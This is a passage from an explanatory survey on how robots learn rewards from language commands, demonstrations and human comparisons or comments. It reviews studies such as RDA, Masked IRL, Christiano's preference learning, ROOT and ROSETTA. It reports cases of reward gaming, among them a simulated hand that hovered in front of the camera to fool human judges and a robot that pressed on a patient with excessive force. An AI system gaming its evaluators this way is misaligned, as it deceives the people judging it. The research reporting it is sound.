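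Their own system, RDA, adds a vision-language model that watches videos of the attempts. It splits the command into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1 and explains the score. In one round, the robot leaned its torso on the box and shoved. The vision-language model gave "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5 and noted the weak hand contact. RDA then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and changed the code to match. The new code multiplies the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact readings, so the robot gets none of that reward if either hand comes off.

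The box reached its target reliably within two rounds, but at that point the behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Further rounds raised this score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for *Eureka*'s method. Stopping when the success rate reached 100% would have left a robot that pushes packages with its chest. The search took five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 training runs.

Another model, GPT-4.1, produced those scores for following the instruction, and there are reasons to be careful with them. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos from several methods, including RDA, and rated whether the robot had done the task and whether it had moved naturally. No method consistently managed both on the humanoid tasks or on a set of simulated care tasks. In one care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though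 it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force doesn't show up on video, so the researchers recommend giving a model that judges attempts the relevant measurements along with the pictures. The study was very small, with only two raters, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgment.

A robot can also game a learned reward model. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it.

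### Other ways that generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why reward code fails, mostly in simple grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one common failure, *reward flooding*, small rewards for every step add up to outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task only about 5% of the time. The other common failure was misreading the simulator, such as using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the intermediate rewards were too small to guide the agent.

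A reward function for "jump" could easily fail in either of the two common ways. If it gave the robot a few points for every moment spent upright, the robot would learn to stand still, and if it read the wrong foot sensor, it would reward hopping on one leg.

Wang and colleagues ran short trial trainings, diagnosed the failure and told the language model what to fix. On the harder key-and-door task, the success rate was 58% with a single attempt at the reward and 98% with this refinement. But the refined version had also received better instructions from the start. When they gave both versions the same full description of the simulator and warnings about common failures, refinement no longer made a statistically reliable difference for any of three language models on either of two tasks. It would be sensible to put the warnings in the first prompt, which requires no extra training runs, before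 trying more rounds of refinement.

Their diagnosis also backfired on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The software treated a high reward with a low success rate as a sign that the robot was gaming the reward. Since the hopping task had no test for success, the rate was always zero, so the software flagged gaming every round and the language model kept removing useful terms. The resulting robot scored 525. Training with the simulator's own reward for the same total number of episodes gave 882, so the original reward was fine and the robot just needed more training.

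An ordinary reward function scores only the current situation and action, so it can't enforce "deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another" unless something records what the robot delivered last. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write two reward functions. The high-level one scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the low-level one scores how the robot carries out the current subtask. For the package, "ring the bell before putting it down" would belong in the high-level function, and "go slowly while holding it" in the low-level one.

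Thirty people watched videos from two of the simulated tasks and rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions, from 1 to 5. For delivering one type of supply at a time, the two-level rewards averaged 4.76 and ordinary ones 2.42. For chopping salad ingredients in a set order, they averaged 4.47 and 1.70. An ordinary reward could have handled the chopping, but the code was so hard to write that only one candidate got it right.

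The comparison somewhat favours the two-level version, because its prompts described the subtasks and separated instructions about order from those about manner. Engineers could also add the missing memory to an ordinary reward. Still, the two-level split is convenient in a feedback loop, because a person can change the order of the steps without changing how the robot performs each one. Someone has to define the subtasks beforehand, which is reasonable for a delivery but probably unnecessary for a single jump.

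### Using a demonstration to fill in what a command omits

All of these methods start from words. A person can also show the robot what they mean, but a demonstration, like an approved attempt, can fit more than one goal. If someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee along a curved path, they may be avoiding the laptop, keeping close to the person at the desk, or both. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes someone on a video call who wants coffee on their desk without the robot getting close to them or their laptop, but who might not think to say so.

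Masked IRL, the method Hwang and colleagues developed, uses the demonstration and the command to clarify each other. (IRL stands for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out a reward function from examples of behaviour.) It has four steps:

1. A person moves the arm through the task and gives a short command, such as "Stay away".
2. A language model compares the person's path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person's path bends away from the laptop, the model completes the command as "Stay away from the laptop". If several completions fit, it returns them all.
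3. A language model then goes through the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person, and marks each as relevant or irrelevant. This list is the *mask*.
4. A neural network learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations. During training, the software randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the network if its reward changes in response.

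The network therefore tries to minimise

(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. A simpler approach would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, and Hwang and colleagues tried that too. It worked with perfect masks but did poorly with the language model's, because one mistake could permanently hide something that mattered.

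A similar method that used the words but no masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to predict preferences equally well. In simulation, Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, but it still needs many preferences to learn from. For the tests on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. In return, a single reward model can follow new instructions without retraining.

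Completing the vague commands was less reliable. The language model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The test had only six possible preferences, and the researchers had made the vague commands by removing words from clear ones. An error rate of nearly one in four is too high to use the completed commands without checking them. But because each one is a plain sentence, such as "Stay away from the laptop", the robot could show it to the person before training starts, and they could correct it in a few seconds.

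This suits the package better than the jump, because few people could push a robot through a leap by hand. A sender could guide the robot along part of the route and say "carefully", and their detours would help show what they are worried about. The method can only pick up conditions that affect the path, though, so a demonstration on a dry day would not show how the robot should treat puddles.

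## Collecting judgements of what the robot did

Once the robot has made a few attempts, somebody has to judge how well each one follows the command. The judge can answer yes or no, give a rating, say which of two attempts is better (a *comparison*), or comment in their own words. Information in the table is given in bits, where one bit is the amount gained from answering a question with two equally likely answers.

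| Form | Effort | Information in one answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Very low | At most 1 bit, and far less if nearly every attempt fails | The judge's standard shifts with what they expect of the robot |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Low | At most 2.3 bits | The judge gives different numbers to equally good attempts |
| Comparison | Low, but there are two clips to watch | At most 1 bit | The judge picks the better of two bad attempts, and nobody learns that both were bad |
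| Free words | Highest | No fixed limit; can name a feature nobody had listed | The comment is vague, or covers only what the judge happened to notice |

Yes-or-no answers are quick, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a robot needs more of them to learn. They are least informative in the early rounds. If 95% of attempts fail, a "no" is expected, and the average answer carries only 0.29 bits. A comparison is still useful at that stage because one failure is usually closer to success than the other. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about progress, which is hard to score in a failed attempt because it may rise and fall.

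Ratings are less informative than they look. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often gave different ratings to attempts that the simulator scored about the same. Robots trained on these ratings still did nearly as well as robots trained on perfectly consistent ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots.

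People also make errors when they compare clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measured an error rate of 12.8% when experts compared clips in pairs, and 10.8% when they used an interface for comparing whole groups. Studies usually count a choice as an error when it disagrees with the simulator's own reward, but a judge may have a good reason to disagree. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most people shown one type of pair preferred the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. If the command is "jump", the reward function may have failed to account for that clumsiness.

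Free comments in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, ranged from 4 to 226 words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that language is expressive but often vague and ambiguous, so a comment meant to clarify a command can itself be unclear. To address this, the paper collects a comparison together with a reason for it. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which tests robots by having people compare videos, found that requiring a written reason made the comparisons more accurate.

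Asking people to compare two attempts and give a one-sentence reason is probably the best default. An answer such as "The left one, because its body dips before it rises" takes a few seconds longer than a click, but it shows the engineers which feature determined the choice. A yes-or-no question about whether the better attempt is acceptable is also useful, because no number of comparisons can establish that.

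### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison contains no number, but the robot needs a numerical reward to train on. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has some total reward R, and that the chance of a judge preferring attempt A to attempt B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

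If the rewards are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, the chance is 73%. If A is ahead by 2.2, e^(−2.2) is about 0.11, so the chance is 1 / 1.11, or about 90%. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game in much the same way.

Engineers learn a reward model by using the formula to infer rewards from the judges' comparisons. They adjust a neural network until its rewards make those comparisons as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice. If the network gave 90% to the attempt the judge chose, the penalty is 0.11. If it gave 90% to the other attempt, the penalty is 2.3, and training changes the network much more.

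Since only differences in reward count, adding 10 points to every attempt would not change the predictions. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero or pass mark, which is another reason to ask separately whether an attempt is acceptable.

The formula also overstates how reliable judges are when the difference is large. At d = 10 it predicts a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. A 90% prediction then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 86%, and no prediction can go above 95%.

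### Updating the readings of "jump"

The same model can help choose between readings. Suppose the team considers three readings of "jump" equally likely: get the feet off the ground, crouch and push with the whole body, or reach the greatest height. The robot makes two attempts. In the first, it crouches deeply and pushes up, but its feet never leave the floor. In the second, it stays limp and just lifts its legs, so its feet leave the floor for a moment. The judge prefers the first attempt.

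How surprising this judgement is depends on the reading. If the judge cares about feet leaving the ground, the leg-lift should win easily, and a lead of, say, 2.2 points gives the crouch a 10% chance. If the judge cares about the crouch and push, the lead reverses and the crouch has a 90% chance. Under "greatest height", neither attempt is much good, but the leg-lift is slightly ahead because its feet went up. A lead of 0.85 points gives the crouch about a 30% chance.

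Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the verdict, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

| Reading | Before | Chance of this verdict | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet off the ground | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 8% |
| Whole-body crouch and push | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 69% |
| Greatest height | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 23% |

The products add up to 0.433, so one click has more than doubled the probability of the second reading, to 0.300 / 0.433 = 69%. Allowing for a judge who answers at random 10% of the time changes the three probabilities only slightly, to 11%, 65% and 24%.

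The 69% is not fully trustworthy because the judge may have meant only that the crouch was a better start. Most people would say that neither attempt was a jump. Christiano and colleagues saw this in a driving game, where judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car. That helped the program learn the game, but it would mislead someone trying to work out what "jump" means. Asking judges for a reason, or giving them a "neither is a jump" button, would help to separate a better start from an actual jump.

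The update also redistributes probability only among the listed readings. If the judge wants a crouch, a push and a clean landing, but that reading isn't on the list, no comparison can give it any probability until someone adds it.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers had been training programs from human ratings and comparisons for years, but mostly on simple tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the approach could scale to deep neural networks. They trained the robot, collected comparisons and updated the learned reward model at the same time.

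In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

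The backflip shows that people can convey a movement they recognise but can't easily define. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous commands, because the researchers made those comparisons themselves and knew what they wanted. For eight more ordinary tasks, most of the judges were contractors, but the researchers gave them specific rules. For the four-legged Ant, for example, the first criterion was standing upright, then the height of its centre, with speed to the right as a tie-breaker if both robots were upright or neither was. The judges therefore already had an interpretation of the task, and their comparisons only had to convey it. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the simulator's own reward.

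The experiments also showed that judging has to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the network learned only part of the goal, and the programs exploited what it had missed. One learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips could not have shown this behavior because the program wasn't yet good enough to produce it.

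### What a camera or a short clip hides

Judges can assess only what the video shows. In the best-known case, a simulated hand hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. From the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding the object, so judges preferred those clips and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

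Judges can misread a jump just as easily. A leap forward looks much like a leap straight up when seen from the front, and judges can't tell from above whether the feet have left the floor. A camera that follows the robot keeps it centred, so a robot that travels two metres can seem to stay in place. A low, fixed camera at the robot's side, with a grid on the floor, solves most of these problems, and a second camera overhead would show sideways drift.

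Short clips can leave out part of the movement. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which is long enough to show the leap scored in the last section, when the robot's feet were off the floor for 0.3 seconds. But a clip that starts at a random moment will often cut off the crouch or the landing, and judges can't object to landings they never see. Clips for this command should start before the crouch and run until the robot is standing still, probably about three seconds.

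Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. That rule makes sense for a repeating gait, but not for a delivery, where the important moment might be the last two seconds at the door.

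Video also doesn't show forces, as with the robot that scratched a patient's itch. The simulator's original reward penalised large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because judges could not see them. Anyone who wants to limit motor wear or hard landings can keep a separate term for them in the reward. It may matter less whether people watch a recording or the robot itself. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* cites studies in which people gave similar feedback either way, at least for simple tasks.

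The team also has to decide which attempts to show the judges. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the comparisons, then showed them the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

When the list of readings is short, a person can pick the pairs by hand. After the first verdict on "jump", the two most likely readings are the crouch and push, at 69%, and the greatest height, at 23%. A useful next pair would be a low jump from a deep crouch and a higher, stiff-legged bounce. Suppose the judge would choose the deep crouch with probability 0.9 under the crouch reading, 0.1 under the height reading and 0.5 under the feet reading. If the judge chooses the deep crouch, the probability of the crouch reading rises to 91%. If the judge chooses the bounce, it falls to 22% and greatest height becomes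 the most likely reading, at 66%. The team would have learned much less about height from a second pair like the first.

It also helps to hide anything that could suggest an answer to the judge. In *Residual Reward Models*, the screen showed each clip's score as a guide for close calls. That could easily influence the judge, and it defeats the purpose if the team is testing the score. *RobotArena ∞* hides which system produced each video, and a team comparing two versions of its reward should do the same.

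### Telling people where to look

A robot's attempt can reveal a requirement nobody had thought to mention, but the person watching still has to notice it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The mug had to stay upright, low, and away from both a laptop and people. The robot's first set of demonstrations had left one of these four features unsettled.

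Each participant gave new demonstrations by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed what it would currently do. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. On average, the learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When people had watched the robot instead, the reward got worse by 0.016, about the same as with no guidance. People who had only watched often misidentified which feature was the problem.

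The gain was small and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, it could assume that people were attending to that feature and give their demonstrations more weight for it. Without the extra weight, the reward got worse here too. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing which feature the person had in mind. The task was also easier because the robot always named the right feature. In practice, it would have to guess the feature, for example by checking which features vary most across the demonstrations.

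Participants did not find the task less work with the named feature. Five preferred the named feature, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to a path they had seen.

Naming a feature makes people pay less attention to the others. Demonstrations varied more on the features that the robot had not mentioned. For judging jumps, it would make sense to show the attempt and get the judge's unprompted reaction before saying something like "we don't know whether height matters to you". Mentioning height first could keep the judge from raising an objection to the landing.

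People also apply different standards to different robots. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes, and to push it towards the right hole when necessary. Without help, the arm would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% for the rest. People supervising the worse arm didn't step in on 11% of the attempts that would have failed, compared with 3% for the better arm. They interfered in 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 10% for the better arm.

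The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People also missed more of the necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Silence therefore doesn't reliably mean approval, so a team should ask for an explicit verdict on every attempt it plans to learn from.

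### Five rounds of judging Pepper's gestures

Most of these studies collect one batch of judgements. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for five rounds on Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures while it talks. GPT-4.1, a language model, wrote code for gestures to accompany 50 fixed phrases, such as greetings and apologies. In each round, 50 new participants watched 20 videos each, rated from 1 to 5 how expressive, relevant and fluid the gestures were, and could add comments.

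The researchers converted the average ratings into comparisons between gestures and fine-tuned the model on these comparisons. They also had the model summarise the comments, then added the summaries and ratings to its prompt for the next round.

Ratings were higher in round five than in round one on all three scales, but the improvement was modest. Relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78 for phrases of encouragement, and expressiveness rose by at most 0.32 for any type of phrase. Ratings rose most in round two, then lost part of that gain before recovering. A team that stopped after round three might have concluded that feedback no longer helped.

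After some participants objected to Pepper's arm movements, the model largely stopped using the arms in round two, and by round three it often just nodded. Complaints about how the arms moved had become a rule against moving them, which can easily happen when a summary drops the context. Similarly, if a judge calls a robot's jump "too violent", the robot could end up barely jumping.

In round five, the model was also reusing gestures from earlier rounds. When the researchers removed the history of feedback from its prompt, it used the same four or five gestures for everything. The participants rated each gesture separately, and none of the three scales measured variety, so repetition did not directly lower the ratings. To measure a quality of a set of attempts, such as variety, a study needs to ask participants about the whole set.

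Using new participants each round kept people from getting tired or used to the robot, but the scores for rounds one and five therefore come from different people. Lee and colleagues had enough ratings that differences between the groups probably don't explain the improvement. A team with fewer judges would do better to have the same people compare old and new videos directly, without telling them which is which.

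### Models as judges

A loop that tries dozens of reward functions produces more video than most people are willing to watch, so engineers increasingly let a model do the judging. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe a recent system of this kind. They note that software can't evaluate the behavioural gap directly because the standard is the user's own. ROOT uses a model's opinion of the video as a substitute:

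1. A language model expands the command into a fuller description, including likely ways to fail, and writes several reward functions.
2. The robot trains from scratch on each one, and the software records the result from several angles.
3. A video-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes how the behaviour differs from the description.
4. The software stores the reward code, the trained policy, the measurements and the comments in a tree, in which each new reward function branches off the one it revises. It keeps the failures too.
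5. A language model proposes which earlier reward to return to and what to change. A second role challenges the proposal and a third makes the decision. The process then goes back to step 2 with the new reward.
6. When the budget runs out, the system picks the policy whose recorded description best matches the command.

The tree lets the system return to a partly successful version after a bad revision. Other models rated how well the behaviour matched the command, giving an alignment score out of 5. On three of the tasks, removing the memory cut the average score from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video comments as well cut it to 1.84.

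Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks. Hopper had to hop forward and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to run, both as fast as possible. Ant had to crawl sideways like a crab and creep forward like a spider. The Go2, a four-legged robot, had to trot, pace and canter. Three models not used in the search then rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5, based on videos from the left, the right and above, with facts from the simulator to help them recognise falls. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the best of five earlier methods averaged 3.56.

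People also compared ROOT's videos of the crab, the spider and the canter with those from the earlier methods. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04 to 0.53, where 0 means no preference.

The two results are not directly comparable, since the 3.56 is the best rival's score over all seven tasks, while people saw all five rivals on only three. On those three tasks, the published scores show that the models gave ROOT an average of 3.98 and the five rivals about 2.9. A lead of more than a point out of 5 therefore went with a fairly weak preference among people. The two findings are consistent, because a method can have a higher average and still barely win, or lose, many comparisons. But a large gain in a model's score may be a small gain, or none, for the person who gave the command.

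The models' scores also missed differences that the simulator could measure. For the trot, the models gave ROOT 4.67 and a rival called Language2Reward 4.61. The simulator's measure, which combines staying upright, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, was 87% for ROOT and 10% for Language2Reward. Another rival, LAPP, got 3.94 from the models and 0% from the simulator. Some of these low percentages could be due to the wrong speed rather than the wrong gait, but the models' ratings barely reflected a very large difference. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that such ratings can't establish correct coordination by themselves.

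People preferred ROOT's crab and spider even though some of the rivals followed the required foot pattern more accurately, so the simulator's measure doesn't settle how well a robot did either.

A model built specifically to judge robot behaviour may do better. Liang and colleagues trained ROBOMETER on more than a million recordings of robots and people, including many failures. It was 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones. However, it is designed for object-handling tasks and uses only eight frames from each video. In a three-second clip, those frames are about 0.4 seconds apart, so a jump that keeps the robot in the air for 0.3 seconds could fall entirely between two of them.

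For now, the best use of a model judge is probably to reject obvious failures and reduce forty attempts to four or five. Sensors can check the footfalls and forces, and people can compare the remaining attempts. Before relying on the model even for this, the team should have it judge about 50 pairs that people have already judged. If the model agrees with them on 40, the true rate of agreement is probably between 70% and 90%. That is good enough for a first pass through simulated jumps, but not for deciding that a delivery robot is safe, where the failures that matter may be too rare to appear in any of the videos. If people disagree with each other about the 50 pairs, the model has no single standard to match.

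## Revising the instruction after watching

When a judge watches a robot jump and says "no, higher", the right response depends on what led to the comment. The robot may have been trying for 40 centimetres and reached only 20. It may have reached the height it trained for, because the engineers took "jump" to mean a small hop. Or the judge may have wanted a small hop, watched one, and decided that a bigger jump would be better.

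| What happened | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Poor execution: the goal was right, but the robot fell short of it | The training | The goal and all earlier judgements |
| Misreading: the goal was never what the person meant | The reading and the reward function | Earlier judgements |
| Change of mind: the person now wants something else | The command, recorded as a new one | The old version, in case the person wants it back |

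Engineers can usually spot poor execution themselves by checking whether the attempt met the goal they wrote down. If it met the goal, they can show the judge their interpretation of the instruction, such as "hop about 20 centimetres straight up", and ask whether the judge originally meant that. Some judges won't know, because they had no height in mind until they saw the robot hop.

It still matters whether the instruction was misread or the judge changed their mind, because that affects what to do with the comparisons the judge has already made. If the instruction was misread, those comparisons remain good evidence, since the judge was applying the same standard all along. If the judge changed their mind, a reward model that keeps training on the old comparisons will steer the robot back towards the hop.

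### Working out what "no" rejects

In one example from *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a person watched a simulated robot arm push a ball towards a target and commented, "no, get it to the center". "It" is the ball, "the center" is the centre of the target, and "get" means push. The robot had already trained to push the ball to the centre, so the person was rejecting the attempt but not the goal. The person had earlier asked, "can it start further back?", and presumably still wanted that. The system, also called ROSETTA, rewrote the comment to say that the robot had failed to push the ball to the centre of the target and should do so while still starting further back.

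ROSETTA has three modules, each of which prompts a language model:

1. *Preference grounding* (GPT-4o) uses images and measurements from the last attempt to describe what the robot did. It then rewrites the person's comment in unambiguous terms and updates a one-sentence statement of the goal.
2. *Staging* (GPT-4o) breaks the goal into steps that training can reward one at a time. For "nestle the ball into the bin", one step was to reward the robot for placing the ball in the corner of the bin, within a tight tolerance.
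3. *Coding* (o1-mini) turns the plan into a reward function and checks it against a list of common mistakes, such as errors in geometry. This produces several versions. The robot trains on up to three of them, and the person picks the video they like best.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 116 comments, grouped into 35 sequences of two to four. The same person watched and commented throughout a sequence, so later comments could build on or contradict earlier ones. After 86% of the comments, the person was more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one. The robot's average success rate was 87%. The abstract of the 2026 version of *ROSETTA*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the same figures.

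People picked their favourite video before rating it, which made an improvement more likely than if they had been given only one result. "Success" means that the robot met the condition in the reward code that ROSETTA had written, so a robot that perfectly carries out a misreading of the instruction counts as successful.

When the researchers removed the grounding module and passed people's comments on unchanged, the success rate stayed high, but people were less satisfied. Some comments, such as "other one actually", made sense only in context. People were more satisfied after 85% of these comments with grounding, and after 70% without it. The project's web page, *ROSETTA*, explains that the later modules often ignored an unclear comment and returned the old reward function, so the robot did the old task very well.

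The opposite also happened. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a spot next to the bin instead of picking it up. They chose a video of a gentle push that didn't get the ball there, with a success rate of zero, over versions that carried it to the right place. Pushing mattered more to them than position, but nobody could have known that from the comment. A team that selected versions by success rate would have discarded the one this person wanted.

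ROSETTA outperformed Eureka and Text2Reward on comments that changed the task. On plain corrections, which made up about a quarter of all comments, the older systems did as well or better. Each system had only one round to respond, but the older two are designed to refine a single goal over several, so more rounds might have increased their lead on corrections. It therefore seems sensible to make a small edit when the execution was poor, and to reinterpret the whole task only when the comment changes it.

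People could phrase their comments however they liked, but they couldn't request every behavior. For example, the researchers ruled out "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down", because the reward function didn't track whether the robot had already paused. The best robots trained on that request paused and never moved again. "Hold the crouch for a second, then leap" could fail in the same way.

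### What "farther" does to a reward

Comments like "higher", "slower" and "move farther from the cube" give a direction but no stopping point. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, developed a way to learn a reward from such comments:

1. The researchers collect pairs of attempts, each with a phrase describing how the second differs from the first. The phrase doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" fits a pair if the second attempt is faster, even if everyone would like the robot to slow down.
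2. Two neural networks convert the attempts and the phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). Training adjusts the networks until each phrase's vector points in the same direction as the difference between its two attempts.
3. A person watches one new attempt and says "move farther from the cube". The software adds the vector for this phrase to the vector for the attempt. The sum represents an imaginary attempt that is like the real one but farther from the cube.
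4. The reward model learns that the person prefers the imaginary attempt to the real one, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for ordinary comparisons.

The person chose to comment on the distance rather than the robot's speed, so distance is probably the more important improvement. The reward model therefore also learns to prefer the imaginary attempt to the ones that other comments would have produced.

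Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on distance and 0.5 on speed, and that each phrase changes its own feature by one unit. The attempt that is farther from the cube scores 1 point higher than the original, so its predicted chance of being preferred is 73%. It scores only 0.5 points higher than the faster attempt, which gives a 62% chance. Training on the comment raises both percentages, and it can do this by increasing the weight on distance and reducing the weight on speed, even though the comment was only about the cube.

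A weighted sum like this keeps rewarding the robot for moving farther away, however far it already is. If the task is to pick up the cube, too much weight on distance would stop the robot from ever touching it. Hirota and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, which can learn a limit, but probably only if someone says "closer" at some point.

In their main study with a real robot, ten people taught an arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 comments in one session and made 20 comparisons in another. Participants' survey scores were on average 23.9% higher for comments. Commenting also took 11.3% less time per answer, even with typing, because people had only one video to watch. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of comments.

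The researchers also tried a simpler method that skips the reward model and picks the available attempt that best fits the latest comment. In simulation this improved the robot's behaviour but never reached the best attempt. Because the method ignored earlier comments, it could cycle among several fairly good attempts. Anyone revising a reward by hand can make the same mistake by fixing the newest complaint and forgetting the previous one.

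The method needs a lot of preparation. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 attempts and 496 phrases, all about features they had chosen beforehand. In the two simulated tasks, the networks got the direction of the difference wrong in 15% to 17% of test cases. The method can't yet handle a comment like "Be careful around that stove", because it is vague and doesn't specify a direction.

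### When corrections pile up

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) looks at what happens over a whole series of corrections. Its method, FLEX, edits the list of *features* that the robot's reward takes into account, such as the distance to a laptop. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

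- *Add*: put the distance to the laptop on the list, if nothing there already covers the complaint.
- *Generalize*: broaden "laptop" to all electronic devices, because the person probably wants to protect those too.
- *Mask*: remove features that don't matter for this task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then determine how much weight each remaining feature gets.

The researchers tested FLEX in simulation on sequences of five corrections, moving or replacing objects between corrections. One robot carried coffee past electronics, another a lit candle past things that could burn, and a third a bowling ball past things that could break. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The three comparison methods needed more corrections and got worse as the corrections accumulated.

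One reason was that they gathered *spurious features*, which fit the examples but don't matter to the person. If the bowl is beside the laptop, a path that curves away from one also curves away from the other. A robot with both on its list may give some weight to avoiding the bowl, which does no harm until someone moves it. The robot then takes a pointless detour, and the person complains. A method that can only add features responds by making the list even longer.

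In a simpler test on a grid, one scenario required all three edits. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that only added features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list and only removed them scored 0.83. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78. This method was also erratic, scoring 0.99 when it had to add one feature and remove another but only 0.64 when it just had to add one. Asking separately what to add, broaden and remove worked better than the single rewrite, which most teams would probably try first.

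Twelve people also corrected simulated robots in their own words. They rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the two methods it was compared with, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers had told them what the robot should end up doing, so they could not change their minds about the goal. The broadening step relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers acknowledge fails for personal or unusual preferences. For example, someone might worry about a new laptop but not about an old phone. A robot that has broadened a rule should show the new version to the person before using it.

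FLEX also doesn't account for how much a feature matters. If someone says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", it records only that the laptop is relevant, which it had already recorded. The method from Hirota and colleagues is designed for such comments, but can't add a feature that was missing from its training data. A team needs a way both to add features and to adjust how much they matter.

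Asking people to explain their preferences is another way to keep a reward model from relying on spurious features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports that a reward model trained with these explanations was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions changed.

### This time, or every time?

A sender watching a delivery robot might give an *instruction* such as "put it down here", which picks out one action in one situation. The sender might also give a *description* of what they value, such as "keep glass upright", which still applies at the next house.

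Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each is more useful. Their answer depends on the *horizon* H, the number of choices the listener will make before getting more guidance. The average value of a remark is

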